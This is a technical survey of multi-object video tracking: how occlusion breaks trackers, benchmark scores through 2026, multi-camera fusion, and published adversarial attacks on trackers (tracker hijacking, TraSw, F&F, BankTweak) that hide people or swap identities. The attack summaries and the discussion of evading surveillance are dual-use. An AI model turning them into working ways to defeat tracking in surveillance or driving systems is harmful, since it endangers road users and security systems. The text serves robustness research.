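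Nobody in these videos is trying to evade tracking, whether by wearing a pattern designed to defeat the detector or by deliberately stopping behind a pillar. The dancers look alike because of their costumes, and detectors find them easily. The scores therefore measure accidental failures and are weak evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. They also average over everybody in view, so in a video with 127 people per image, a tracker that never registers one of them loses less than one point of MOTA.

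### Half a second behind a van

When an occlusion hides a pedestrian completely, the tracker has only its prediction of where she will be. If two boxes of equal size and width w differ by a sideways shift d, their overlap is

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, put a pedestrian close to the camera in MOT17 at about 50 by 300 pixels, and their tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3. With w = 50, the match survives a shift of up to

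d = 50 × (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 27 pixels.

Suppose the tracker's estimate of her velocity is wrong by 2 pixels per frame. After 13 frames the prediction is 26 pixels off and the overlap is 0.32. After 14 frames the overlap is 0.28 and the match fails. At 30 frames per second, that is less than half a second into the occlusion. ByteTrack accepts overlaps as low as 0.2, so its match fails only three frames later.

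A pedestrian can easily cause an error of about 2 pixels per frame by moving sideways at an average rate and then stopping behind the van. Cao and colleagues measured that average at 1.93 pixels per frame in MOT17's training videos.

A tracker can also lose someone who walks steadily, because it estimates velocity from imperfect boxes. If the position of each box has a random error with standard deviation σ, a velocity calculated from two successive boxes has an error of √2 × σ, and after T frames without a detection the predicted position is off by about √2 × T × σ. With σ at one pixel, that is 14 pixels after ten frames and 42 after thirty. Cao and colleagues write that ten frames can shift the prediction by as much as the object's size, which looks overstated for a box 50 pixels wide. Their simplified formula also overestimates the error, since a Kalman filter bases its velocity on more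 than two boxes. The error still grows with every hidden frame, though, and position alone becomes a poor guide within a second or so.

This complicates the choice of R, the limit on missed frames. A low R loses anyone who is briefly hidden. With R = 60, the track of the pedestrian who stopped stays open for two seconds, but from the 14th frame on she can no longer rejoin it by overlap. Anyone else can, if their box happens to fall where the tracker predicts hers. Yang and colleagues' baseline tracker offers new detections to established tracks, including lost ones, before it considers starting a new track. A man who walks out from behind the van at the right spot could therefore take over her number with his first detection. (Attackers can also cause such takeovers deliberately, as "Digital attacks on trackers in recorded video" describes.)

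Keeping lost tracks for longer than a second makes little difference on the benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues doubled R from one second to two, HOTA fell by 0.06 points on MOT17 and 0.17 on DanceTrack, and rose by 0.02 on MOT20. The occlusion calculation may explain this, since their tracker matched by position alone at this stage. They didn't test an R much below one second, so the experiment doesn't show how much dropping lost tracks sooner would reduce HOTA. Lowering H, the number of detections needed to start a track, from three to two raised HOTA slightly on all three benchmarks.

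Small differences between trackers' benchmark scores may well be noise. *DOA-SORT*'s tracker beat OC-SORT by 1.6 points of HOTA on DanceTrack's 25 validation videos, but it did better on only 14 of them and worse on 11, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What each repair fixes

ByteTrack adds a second round of matching for low-confidence detections, which helps with partial occlusion. On MOT17 validation videos, Zhang and colleagues counted 159 identity switches with ByteTrack and 291 with SORT, using the same detector. IDF1 was 79.3 with ByteTrack and 76.9 with SORT. When they matched the low-confidence detections by appearance instead of overlap, ByteTrack's identity switches increased to 231.

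The extra round seems to contribute less than the paper's most striking results suggest. Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to nine existing trackers, including CenterTrack. Replacing CenterTrack's whole linking procedure raised its IDF1 from 64.2 to 74.0, while adding only the extra round raised it to 64.8. Yang and colleagues added the extra round to a tracker they had already improved in other ways, and it raised AssA by 0.4 points on MOT17, 0.2 on MOT20 and 0.4 on DanceTrack.

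ByteTrack discards weak detections that match no existing track, and by default it starts a new track only from a detection with a score above 0.6. The extra matching round can therefore help against an evader who already has a track, but not against one whose score stays below that threshold from the moment they appear.

OC-SORT, the tracker that Cao and colleagues introduced, corrects the errors that build up while a person is hidden. Say the tracker last saw a pedestrian at pixel 400, moving 5 pixels per frame, and she reappears ten frames later at pixel 430. The prediction is 450, and the overlap of 0.43 is still enough for a match. But SORT's filter may keep much of the wrong velocity and lose her again a few frames later. OC-SORT draws a straight line between the two sightings, at times t₁ and t₂, and fills in a position z for each hidden frame t:

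z(t) = z(t₁) + (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁) × (z(t₂) − z(t₁))

It then reruns the filter over the gap as if the detector had reported these positions, which brings the velocity down to about 3 pixels per frame. This happens only after a successful match, so it prevents a second loss but not the first.

OC-SORT also changes the matching in two ways. It penalises any match that would require a sudden change of direction, and it compares leftover detections with the place where each lost person was last seen, as well as with the predicted place. The second change could recover the pedestrian who stops behind the van, provided she comes out on the side where she went in.

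On DanceTrack's validation videos, AssA was 31.0 without any of these changes, 32.2 with the rerun filter, 35.0 with the direction penalty added and 35.3 with all three. On MOT17, the same steps gave 66.8, 68.0, 69.0 and 68.9. Yang and colleagues found much less benefit in their tracker. The rerun filter lowered HOTA on DanceTrack by 0.4 to 0.8 points and made almost no difference elsewhere, and the direction penalty slightly lowered HOTA on all three benchmarks. Their tracker already gave less weight to uncertain detections, which may have prevented some of the errors that OC-SORT corrects. They also trained and validated on different videos, whereas Cao and colleagues followed the usual MOT17 practice of cutting each video in half, so that many of the same people appear in both parts.

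Yang and colleagues gained more from a simpler change. Their tracker does not start a new track when a detection heavily overlaps an existing track, on the assumption that the detection is a duplicate. This raised AssA by 3.3 points on MOT17 and 2.7 on DanceTrack. As a result, however, someone who comes into view close behind a tracked person probably gets no track until the two separate.

Appearance features matter most when position is uninformative, as after a long gap. Adding them to position raised AssA in Yang and colleagues' tracker by 0.9 points on MOT17, 0.4 on MOT20 and 4.1 on DanceTrack. Sun and colleagues had found that, for dancers with perfect boxes, adding appearance to overlap and motion cut AssA from 54.8 to 43.2. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues used an existing network, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs further on each benchmark. Even with that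 training, AssA was below 15 when Yang and colleagues' tracker matched dancers by appearance alone.

Appearance matters more in driving footage. BDD100K has a moving camera and labels at a low frame rate, so an object's box can move far between labelled frames. Appearance features cut ByteTrack's identity switches on BDD100K from 27,902 to 9,140. On MOT17, they raised IDF1 by about a point but increased identity switches from 159 to 216.

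Some newer trackers learn what to remember instead of following fixed rules. *TAQ-MOTR* reports that giving its network a memory of existing tracks improved identity tracking, raising AssA by 2.1 points, but slightly worsened detection, lowering DetA by 0.6. Other trackers build on SAM2, a model from Meta that follows an object's outline through a video using a memory of earlier frames. When one dancer passes in front of another, the model can store features of the wrong dancer and then follow that dancer instead. *Towards Automatic Video Annotation with ASH* (2026) attributes the strong DanceTrack result of one such tracker, SAM2MOT, to a component that finds and deletes these corrupted memories.

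Managing this memory can have a very large effect. *LiAM-SAM* (2026), whose tracker handles a track's memory differently at different stages of the track, reports 96% fewer identity switches than a plain combination of SAM2 and a detector, and a 20-point rise in AssA. The large gain also reflects how badly the unprotected memory performed among people who often cover one another.

### Scores in 2026

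Recent results look very different when detection and association are scored separately. The last column gives the association accuracy (AssA) that Cao and colleagues reported for OC-SORT in 2022.

| Benchmark | Tracker | HOTA | DetA | AssA | AssA of OC-SORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 | GateMOT | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| MOT20 | GateMOT | 62.8 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| DanceTrack | LiAM-SAM | 79.6 | 87.3 | 72.6 | 40.2 |

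The MOT17 and MOT20 scores come from *GateMOT* (2026). Other trackers score higher. *Towards Automatic Video Annotation with ASH* names SPAM as the top-ranked specialist on MOT17, with a HOTA of 67.5, and *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reports 65.2 on MOT20. These are only about 3 to 4 points above OC-SORT's 63.2 and 62.1. One reason, according to *SAMOFT* (2026), is that the two benchmarks contain few videos and mostly straight movement, so better motion models have little to improve.

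Progress on DanceTrack has been much faster, and most of it seems to come from association. LiAM-SAM still reached an AssA of 70.6 with the detector that ByteTrack's developers had released years earlier. Even in the best result, detection scores 87.3 and association only 72.6, so a tracker that finds nearly all the dancers still loses or confuses a substantial share of their identities. A second camera can help by capturing a person whom the first has lost, as discussed in "What additional cameras recover in multi-camera benchmarks".

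## What additional cameras recover in multi-camera benchmarks

How much a second camera helps depends mainly on whether its view overlaps the first camera's, because overlapping views let the system match people by position instead of by appearance.

### Putting several views on one map

With overlapping cameras, most current systems project what each camera records onto a shared map of the ground. Calibration describes a camera's position, direction and lens by a 3 × 4 matrix P, which turns a point (X, Y, Z) in the scene into a pixel (u, v), with s as a scaling factor:

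s × (u, v, 1) = P × (X, Y, Z, 1)

A pixel alone doesn't determine a point in space, because everything along one line of sight lands on the same pixel. The system therefore assumes that the point is on the ground (Z = 0). This removes the third column of P, and inverting the remaining 3 × 3 matrix gives one ground position for each pixel.

The assumption holds for the soles of a pedestrian's shoes but not for the rest of her. If a camera hangs at height h and she stands at a horizontal distance D, the projection places a part of her body at height z at a distance of

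D × h / (h − z).

Suppose a camera 4 metres up sees a pedestrian 10 metres away. When its image is projected onto a map of the ground, her shoes land 10 metres from the camera, her waist at 13.3 and the top of her head at 17.4. She becomes a streak about seven metres long that points away from the camera like a shadow. A second camera produces a streak in another direction, and the two meet where she is standing. If a van hides her legs from one camera, the other camera's streak still includes her position, and a neural network can learn to locate pedestrians from the combined map.

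Systems that first detect people in each image usually project a single point onto the map, the middle of the box's bottom edge. If the van covers her up to the knees, half a metre from the ground, the box ends there and the system puts her 1.4 metres too far away. *Bringing Generalization to Deep Multi-View Pedestrian Detection* (Vora, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) identifies this difficulty in finding the ground point as a significant source of error. *MVDGC* (Phan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by placing upright cylinders on the map, projecting each one into every image and collecting features from the area it covers. A visible head or shoulder therefore still helps to locate someone whose feet are hidden.

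The effect of a small calibration error grows with distance. If the camera in the example tilts by half a degree, a point 10 metres away moves by about 25 centimetres on the map, and a point 30 metres away by about 2 metres. Adding cameras can make this worse. *Deep Multi-camera People Detection* (2017) notes that calibration inconsistencies in PETS, an older dataset, became more prominent as more of its views were used, and that researchers avoided using all seven together.

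Some networks tolerate such errors fairly well. *CAPE* (2023) added random rotations of up to 4 degrees to the calibration of two driving detectors, and their average precision fell by only 1.3% and 2.4%. Both detectors take camera geometry as an input to the network instead of projecting every pixel onto the ground. Another countermeasure, according to *NCGR* (2026), is to train the detector on deliberately wrong calibration.

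Cameras also rarely take pictures at exactly the same moment. Vora and colleagues built delays of 20 to 100 milliseconds into their simulated footage to imitate real installations. In 100 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres and a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves half a metre.

### Scores on WildTrack and MultiViewX

The usual score for detection on the map is MODA, multiple object detection accuracy:

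MODA = 1 − (FN + FP) / G

FN is the number of missed people, FP the number of false detections and G the number of labelled positions. A detection counts as correct if it lies within half a metre of the labelled position. A system that misses one person out of 20 and reports one who isn't there has a MODA of 90%. MODA is MOTA without the identity switches. A system's MOTA can still be higher than its MODA, because tracking papers often allow an error of a full metre.

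Two small datasets dominate the field:

| | WildTrack | MultiViewX |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | real, outdoors | computer-generated |
| Cameras | 7 | 6 |
| Area | 12 × 36 metres | 16 × 25 metres |
| Labelled frames | 400, two per second | 400, two per second |
| People per frame | about 20 | about 40 |
| Cameras covering an average spot | 3.74 | 4.41 |

Phan and colleagues give 3.74 as the number of views in which each person is visible. Vora and colleagues define the figure as the average number of cameras that cover a point on the ground. This definition ignores people blocking one another from view, so the number of clear views per person is probably lower.

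In 2020 MVDet, which pioneered fusing learned features on the ground plane, reached a MODA of 88.2 on WildTrack. The best current result on that dataset is 94.7, from the detector introduced in *MV2GF* (Yamane, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026). Phan and colleagues' system scores 94.2 on WildTrack and 95.7 on MultiViewX. For tracking on the map, *MVTrajecter* (Yamane, Masumura and colleagues, 2025) reports an IDF1 of 96.5 and a MOTA of 94.3 on WildTrack. On MultiViewX, where the crowd is about twice as dense, its MOTA is 92.8 but its IDF1 is only 85.8.

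The WildTrack test consists of the last 40 frames, which contain fewer than a thousand labelled positions. One error lowers the score by about 0.1 points, and MV2GF beat its predecessor by the same margin.

Phan and colleagues also compared their system with eight single-camera trackers on the same footage. Their system tracked people on the map, then projected the identities back into each camera's image. On WildTrack, the best single-camera IDF1 was 59.3, compared with 86.0 for their system. On MultiViewX, the scores were 41.1 and 61.8. Detection accuracy on MultiViewX was almost the same for the best single-camera tracker (48.0) and their system (48.1), so the advantage there came from tracking identities more consistently.

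The comparison probably overstates the benefit of extra cameras. At two frames per second, a walking pedestrian moves about 75 centimetres between frames, which is more than the width of her body. Single-camera trackers that rely on boxes overlapping from one frame to the next do badly on such footage, even when nothing hides the pedestrian.

### How much each camera adds

Removing cameras is a more direct test. Sakai, Hotta and colleagues (2026, *GRACE*) ran their GRACE tracker and the earlier TrackTacular with two cameras and with the full set. Recall is the share of labelled people that the system finds.

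| Tracker and dataset | Recall, 2 cameras | Recall, all cameras | IDF1, 2 cameras | IDF1, all cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackTacular, WildTrack | 84.3 | 91.4 | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| GRACE, WildTrack | 88.4 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| TrackTacular, MultiViewX | 71.7 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 78.1 |
| GRACE, MultiViewX | 77.7 | 96.5 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

The extra cameras mattered far more in MultiViewX's denser crowd than in WildTrack's. On WildTrack, 2 to 3% of TrackTacular's detections were false whether it used two cameras or all seven, so the other five cameras mostly helped it find people the first two had missed.

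Sakai and colleagues chose the only pair of WildTrack cameras that covers the whole area, with 45% of it in both views. That allows a rough check on how independent the views are. If each view missed people independently with probability p, TrackTacular's two-camera miss rate of 15.7% would mean

0.55p + 0.45p² = 0.157,

so p would be about 0.24. With 3.74 views of each spot, independent misses would bring the rate down to 0.24^3.74, or about 0.5%. The measured rate was 8.6%, which corresponds to only 1.7 independent looks. The same calculation for GRACE gives 1.9. Both figures are probably too low, since some spots have fewer views than average and some "misses" are people whom the system found but put in the wrong place. Still, in a crowd, the same neighbours can hide a person from several directions at once.

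GRACE's IDF1 on WildTrack barely depends on the number of cameras, partly because of its rules for starting and continuing tracks. It requires a confidence of 0.5 to start a track but only 0.3 to continue one, and it keeps a track for up to two frames without a detection. These rules raised MOTA by 3.4 points with two cameras and by at most 0.8 with three to seven. The rules and the extra cameras largely covered the same short gaps in detection, so their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

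Yamane and colleagues tested MV2GF on a computer-generated scene with six cameras, and removed them one at a time:

| Cameras | MODA | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 96.8 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 79.1 | 93.7 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 67.6 | 86.3 |

The third camera adds 16 points of MODA, and the sixth adds fewer than two. Some of the early gain may come from covering ground the first two cameras didn't show. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, also rises by ten points from two cameras to six, so the extra views remove false detections as well as finding people the others missed.

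All these results concern people whom something hides by accident. A camera with a blocked view contributes little to the map, whereas a camera that sees an adversarial pattern may contribute misleading features. (The attacks themselves are in "Experiments that attack several views at once".)

### New layouts and missing cameras

WildTrack's training and test frames come from a single 200-second recording. Systems train on the first three minutes and are tested on the last 20 seconds, with the same cameras in the same places. Vora and colleagues call the usual evaluation "highly misleading". They point out that several people in the test frames also appear in the training frames, and that many of them hardly move.

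To show how much this matters, they changed the cameras between training and testing. The table compares MVDet with their own model, which averages the features from all views and so does not depend on the number or order of the cameras. Their model also discards one view at random during training.

| Training | Test | MODA, MVDet | MODA, Vora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTrack cameras 1, 3, 5, 7 | the same cameras | 78.2 | 80.8 |
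| WildTrack cameras 1, 3, 5, 7 | cameras 2, 4, 5, 6 | 27.8 | 62.6 |
| all 7 WildTrack cameras | cameras 2, 4, 5, 6 | 16.2 | 79.2 |
| MultiViewX | 6 WildTrack cameras | 17.0 | 66.1 |

In the third row, MVDet had seen all four test cameras during training. It requires exactly seven images, so Vora and colleagues filled the empty places with copies of the remaining views, and the score dropped sharply. For a system of this kind, a broken or covered camera can reduce performance far more than the loss of its view alone would.

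Newer detectors are more accurate on camera layouts they were not trained on. Vora and colleagues assembled GMVD, a larger synthetic dataset with seven scenes and varied camera layouts, and their model scored 80.1 on WildTrack after training on it. MV2GF scores 87.9 under the same conditions. It uses a pretrained network to estimate a 3D position for every pixel, so it places the features of a head at head height instead of spreading them along the ground. MV2GF scores 94.7 when trained on WildTrack itself, so the new layout raises its errors from about 5 to 12 per 100 people.

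However, good tracking on WildTrack doesn't require learning the scene. Hernandez and colleagues' system of linked single-camera trackers uses calibration and a cylinder of fixed height, with no scene-specific model. It matches MVTrajecter's IDF1 of 96.5 and runs at 27 frames per second, compared with about five for MVTrajecter.

### When the views do not overlap

Suppose camera B covers another street, 60 metres from where camera A last recorded the pedestrian. At normal walking speeds, she should arrive 38 to 50 seconds later. A system can learn such travel times from earlier crossings, and the camera layout determines where she could appear next. The travel times and the layout both reduce the number of people the system has to tell apart by appearance.

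Say 20 people enter camera B's view in that window and she is one of them. One of the 20 resembles her stored picture so closely that such a match is ten times as common between two pictures of the same person as between pictures of different people. On that evidence, the chance that this is the pedestrian is

10 / (10 + 19) ≈ 34%.

Without the time window, there might be 100 candidates, and the chance that a match is the right person would be 9%. With the window, and a match that is 100 times as common for the same person as for a different one, the chance would be 84%. Travel time can also mislead the system, since a pedestrian who stops for coffee arrives outside the window.

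A wrong link does more damage than a missing one, as with swapped identities in a single camera. If the system links the woman's track in camera A to a man's track in camera B, and then correctly follows the man to camera C, her record will include his movements in both B and C.

The wrong link can also cause more wrong links, because the stored description of her appearance now includes his. Yamane and colleagues saw signs of this within a single group of overlapping cameras. Their tracker, MVTrajecter, compares each new detection with up to seven past frames separately, and its IDF1 on GMVD was 77.2. When they replaced these comparisons with a running average of each person's appearance, IDF1 fell to 74.8, presumably because the average absorbs features from wrong matches. Errors also build up over successive handovers. If each handover is right 90% of the time, independently of the others,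 the chance of following someone through five is 59%.

*Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) isolates the effect of linking cameras in systems that track objects matching a written description. Turning on the cross-camera module raised IDF1 by 7.3 points with one detector and 10.9 with another, and roughly halved identity switches. IDF1 within each camera hardly changed.

The largest recent tests come from the AI City Challenge, an annual competition. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset for its multi-camera track, which shows warehouses, hospitals and shops, almost entirely in simulation. The dataset mixes overlapping and separate views, so its scores don't isolate the harder case of separate views. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (Shrestha, Nakayama and Scott, 2026) reports the 2026 result from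 the public leaderboard as of mid-August.

| Edition | Cameras in the release | What systems had to track | Best HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 953 | positions of people | 81.2 |
| 2025 | 504 | 3D boxes of people, robots and vehicles | 69.9 |
| 2026 | 342 | the same, without depth data in the real-world test | 56.5 |

Scores fell because the tasks became harder, not because trackers got worse. In 2024 a position could earn credit if it was within 2 metres of the correct one, while the later editions require 3D boxes to overlap.

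In 2024 the two best systems worked offline, so they could use later frames to decide earlier links. The best system that used only past frames scored 67.7. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the use of future frames, though the winner also fused its views before detection. Someone who evades a live system may therefore still be traceable in the recording.

Keeping track of identity remains a weak point in 2026. The leading entry scores 55.6 for detection and 49.4 for association, and the runner-up scores 45.3 and 56.5. Shrestha and colleagues, who came third, show how much linking detections over time matters when the detector stays the same. Their detector fuses all the cameras and carries identities forward by its own method, which gave an association score of 20.8. Adding a network that compares each detection with the tracks of the previous 29 frames raised that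 score to 31.1 and HOTA from 29.6 to 38.0, while detection accuracy rose only from 39.6 to 40.3.

Their system also rejects a link if it would require implausibly fast movement. The distance in metres between the new position and the last known one can be at most

2.5 + 0.15 × (frames since the last sighting).

After half a second this allows 4.75 metres, so many wrong links remain possible in a crowd. The 29-frame memory is a tighter limit. It lasts about a second at 30 frames per second, so a person who spends longer than that in a blind spot between cameras gets a new identity.

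Errors within a single camera's tracking also carry over into the multi-camera result. *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025), an entry in the previous year's challenge, made identities more consistent within each view before combining the views. This raised the association score across the network from 14.7 to 21.2. It also raised the detection score from 13.7 to 18.4, because steadier tracks gave better estimates of where each person's feet were.

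### Looks at the same time and looks later on

Suppose two cameras each have a 30% chance of detecting an evader, independently of each other. The chance that at least one detects her is 51%, whether both watch the same street or each watches a different street that she walks down in turn. For an alarm that goes off whenever it detects anybody, putting the second camera on another street therefore works as well as adding it to the first, except that the detection may come later.

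The two arrangements differ when the system has to match a person's identity across cameras. If the views overlap, one detection is enough to put her on the shared map, and either camera can continue her track when the other loses her. If the views don't overlap, the system can follow her from the first street to the second only if both cameras register her and it links the two tracks. If each camera has a 30% chance of registering her and the link is right 80% of the time, the chance of following her is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%. If camera A never registers her, the system has no earlier track to link to camera B's, however clearly she appears there.

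Separate cameras may have the advantage of more independent views, because by the time a woman reaches another street, the light, the distance and the people around her have probably changed. But the same changes make her harder to recognise. If she takes off a patterned coat on the way, camera B is more likely to detect her but less likely to match her to the woman recorded by camera A.

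## Digital attacks on trackers in recorded video

The tracking errors described so far were accidental. To study deliberate attacks, researchers usually take a recorded video, change the pixels in a few frames and run the tracker on both versions. The versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in the output comes from the altered frames. Researchers can also score the tracker only on the unaltered frames that follow. A program that analysed each image separately would recover at once, so any error that remains comes from the tracker's memory.

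Most of these attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker uses knowledge of the model's internals to calculate which small pixel changes will produce the desired error. These tests leave out the effects of the camera, the lighting and the printing of a pattern. They also leave out the effect on driving, because a recorded video continues unchanged even where a real car would have braked.

### Misleading the motion estimate

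In 2019, Jia and colleagues carried out the first study of this kind on a complete tracking system. They drew 100 clips at random from the Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD100K) driving videos and picked 20 that suited the attack. In ten clips they tried to make a parked car's track drift into the road, and in the other ten they tried to make the track of a car driving ahead drift off the road.

The detector was YOLOv3, a popular network for real-time use. A Kalman filter with overlap matching linked its bounding boxes from frame to frame. Jia and colleagues chose overlap matching partly because two real driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, used it. They altered only a small patch on the back of the target car, but they recalculated the pattern for each frame, which is impossible with a printed sticker.

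"Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough" compared two attacks. One only hid the car from the detector. The other, tracker hijacking, removed the car's real bounding box and made the detector report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlapped the one the tracker had predicted, so the tracker matched it to the car's track, which took on a false velocity. An attack counted as successful if the car's real box no longer matched any existing track once the alterations stopped.

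Hijacking needed two to three consecutive frames on average, with either R = 60 and H = 6 or R = 5 and H = 2. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time. Hiding the car succeeded in at most about 25% of cases unless it lasted for R frames, which is why a reliable attack needs 60 consecutive misses when R = 60. Shorter attacks sometimes worked because the car carrying the camera changed direction while the target was missing, so the target reappeared away from its predicted position.

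Hijacking works "nearly every time" on the assumption that the attack on the detector succeeds in all three frames. Jia and colleagues cite a road test in which a physical attack on a detector succeeded 72% of the time. If frames were independent, such an attack would succeed in all of three given frames 37% of the time, and in all of 60 practically never. Hijacking therefore requires success in far fewer frames, but the pattern must also produce a false box in the right place while hiding the real one.

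After a successful hijack, the tracker continues the old track in the false direction for R frames. It treats the real car as a new object, so the car is missing from the output for H frames. At 30 frames per second, with R = 60 and H = 6, the false track lasts two seconds and the car is missing for 0.2 seconds. With R = 5 and H = 2, these times fall to 0.17 and 0.07 seconds. Lowering R shortens the false track but makes it easier to evade tracking by simply hiding the car from the detector.

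Jia and colleagues warn that either error could cause a crash, though they didn't simulate the driving. The false track seems more serious because it lasts longer. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 56 metres during the two seconds in which another vehicle seems to be cutting in, and it may brake hard in response. It travels less than 6 metres during the 0.2 seconds in which the tracker has lost the real car ahead.

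The effect of a false box also depends on K, the weight the filter gives to new detections. K is larger when the noise setting m is small. If the false box is 40 pixels from the prediction, the track moves 36 pixels with K = 0.9 but 4 with K = 0.1. A small m should therefore make hijacking easier.

The single-frame results don't show this. With one altered frame, hijacking succeeded 50% of the time at a noise setting of 0.1 and 30% of the time at 0.01, a difference of four clips out of 20 that may be chance. In any case, a large m makes the track respond slowly when a real car brakes. Attacks on parked cars needed fewer altered frames than attacks on moving ones, because the false velocity differed more from the parked cars' apparent motion.

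### Attacks on identity

According to *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), studies of hijacking and identity switching usually count an attack as successful if the target ends up with a different ID number, whatever happens to the old one. This measure doesn't distinguish between giving the target an unused number and swapping its number with another object's, although a swap does more damage.

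TraSw, short for Tracklet-Switch, is designed to make a tracker swap two people's identities. In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested it on ByteTrack and on FairMOT, which uses appearance as well as motion. The attack starts when two tracked people overlap, and alters the frames so that each person's detection resembles the other's track. If the tracker makes the wrong match, it updates each track with the wrong person's data, and the swap can last until the end of the video.

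The table gives the share of targeted tracks that each attack broke, with at most 20 altered frames per track.

| Tracker and benchmark | Hiding | Hijacking | TraSw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT, MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 91.0% |
| ByteTrack, MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% |
| FairMOT, MOT20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 96.5% |
| ByteTrack, MOT20 | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% |

Successful TraSw attacks altered 3.5 to 4.7 frames on average. Random noise, used as a control, broke only 4 to 5% of ByteTrack's tracks.

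The hiding results are much higher than Jia and colleagues' 25%, even though trackers of this type typically keep a lost track for about 30 frames. This is probably because every target overlapped another person, and when the detector misses one of two overlapping people, the tracker can match the remaining detection to the wrong track. Lin and colleagues counted only tracks that had existed for at least ten frames and overlapped another person's box by more than 0.2. About 80% of people in most videos met the overlap condition, and about 90% in MOT20. In a crowd, keeping lost tracks for many frames therefore seems to protect a tracker much less than the requirement of R consecutive misses suggests.

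Appearance features gave FairMOT little extra protection. Lin and colleagues broke 90.0% of the targeted tracks on MOT17 by attacking only the boxes, not the features. In one of their examples, two people crossed paths, and their features matched the wrong person even in the unaltered video.

Lin and colleagues call their conditions ideal and note that an offline tracker, which can use later frames, might undo a swap. The later studies of F&F, BankTweak and learned track states left TraSw out of their comparisons, so they don't show how well it would work against the countermeasures that weakened other attacks.

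In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) try to disrupt the tracking of many people at once. They argue that hijacking suits this poorly, because the pixel changes for different targets interfere with one another, and that it also works badly on trackers without a Kalman filter. F&F, named after false negatives and false positives, hides the real box around each person and adds several false ones nearby. One false box inherits the person's number and the others start new tracks. When the real detection returns, the tracker can match it to any of these tracks, and the person often ends up with a new number. The attacker has to know the detector but not the tracker's matching rules.

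Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on SORT, ByteTrack and CenterTrack, using 83 segments of 30 frames from MOT17 and 148 from MOT20. *F&F Attack* reports headline success rates of 75% and 95%, counting an attack as successful if a person's number changed right after the altered frames. The explanation of the attack leaves out the probation period H. A tracker that offers detections to established tracks first would presumably be harder to confuse, because false boxes lasting only a few frames would not become established tracks. Zhou and colleagues discuss the attack's limitations against FairMOT in *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack* (2023).

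Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) raised a broader objection in *BankTweak*. Hijacking and F&F both leave the real box too far from the track's prediction to be matched, so a tracker can counter them by accepting matches over a longer distance. Shin and colleagues found that widening this limit reduced accuracy only slightly on unaltered video.

The BankTweak attack leaves the boxes in place. It alters five frames so that the tracker stores misleading appearance vectors for two people and then swaps their ID numbers. After these frames, the record for each ID contains the other person's true appearance, so the swap persists in the unaltered frames that follow.

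They tested it on MOT17 and MOT20 with Deep SORT, its successor StrongSORT, and MOTDT, all of which store appearance vectors. The table shows IDF1 in the unaltered frames, with the distance limit at its widest.

| Tracker and benchmark | No attack | Hiding | Hijacking | F&F | BankTweak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SORT, MOT17 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 58.0 |
| StrongSORT, MOT17 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 61.8 |
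| MOTDT, MOT17 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 57.8 |
| Deep SORT, MOT20 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 72.9 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
| StrongSORT, MOT20 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 69.4 |
| MOTDT, MOT20 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 66.1 |

The wide limit works well for StrongSORT, but F&F still lowers Deep SORT's score by 8 points on MOT17 and 20 on MOT20. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to Deep SORT matching the most recently seen tracks first, which can leave older tracks with the false boxes.

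They also report that BankTweak does up to 11.8 times as much damage as earlier attacks. That figure comes from StrongSORT on MOT17, where F&F lowers the score by 1.15 points and BankTweak lowers it by 13.6. For Deep SORT on MOT20 the ratio is only 1.4. The wide limit used in these tests also favours BankTweak, because it weakens the older attacks and lets BankTweak target more pairs of people. A designer can't defend against all three attacks by adjusting this limit alone.

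Hiding people for five frames lowered IDF1 by less than one point with every tracker, which is good evidence that memory works as intended against short gaps. These results probably differ from Lin and colleagues' because Shin and colleagues' attack removed every detection while it lasted, so the tracker had no neighbour's box to match to the wrong track.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks like BankTweak impractical because they would require inserting noise directly into the extracted appearance features. That isn't quite accurate, since BankTweak alters pixels. But it still requires knowledge of both the detector and the appearance network, and in Shin and colleagues' scenario, someone intercepts a CCTV feed on its way to the server.

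### Trackers that carry a learned state forward

Bouzidi and colleagues' April 2026 study examines query-propagation trackers such as MOTR, which carry a learned vector for each object from frame to frame. These trackers have no Kalman filter or separate store of appearance vectors for an attacker to corrupt. However, they can carry only a fixed number of vectors, and a bad update passes into later frames. SORT and its relatives, by contrast, start each frame with a fresh set of detections.

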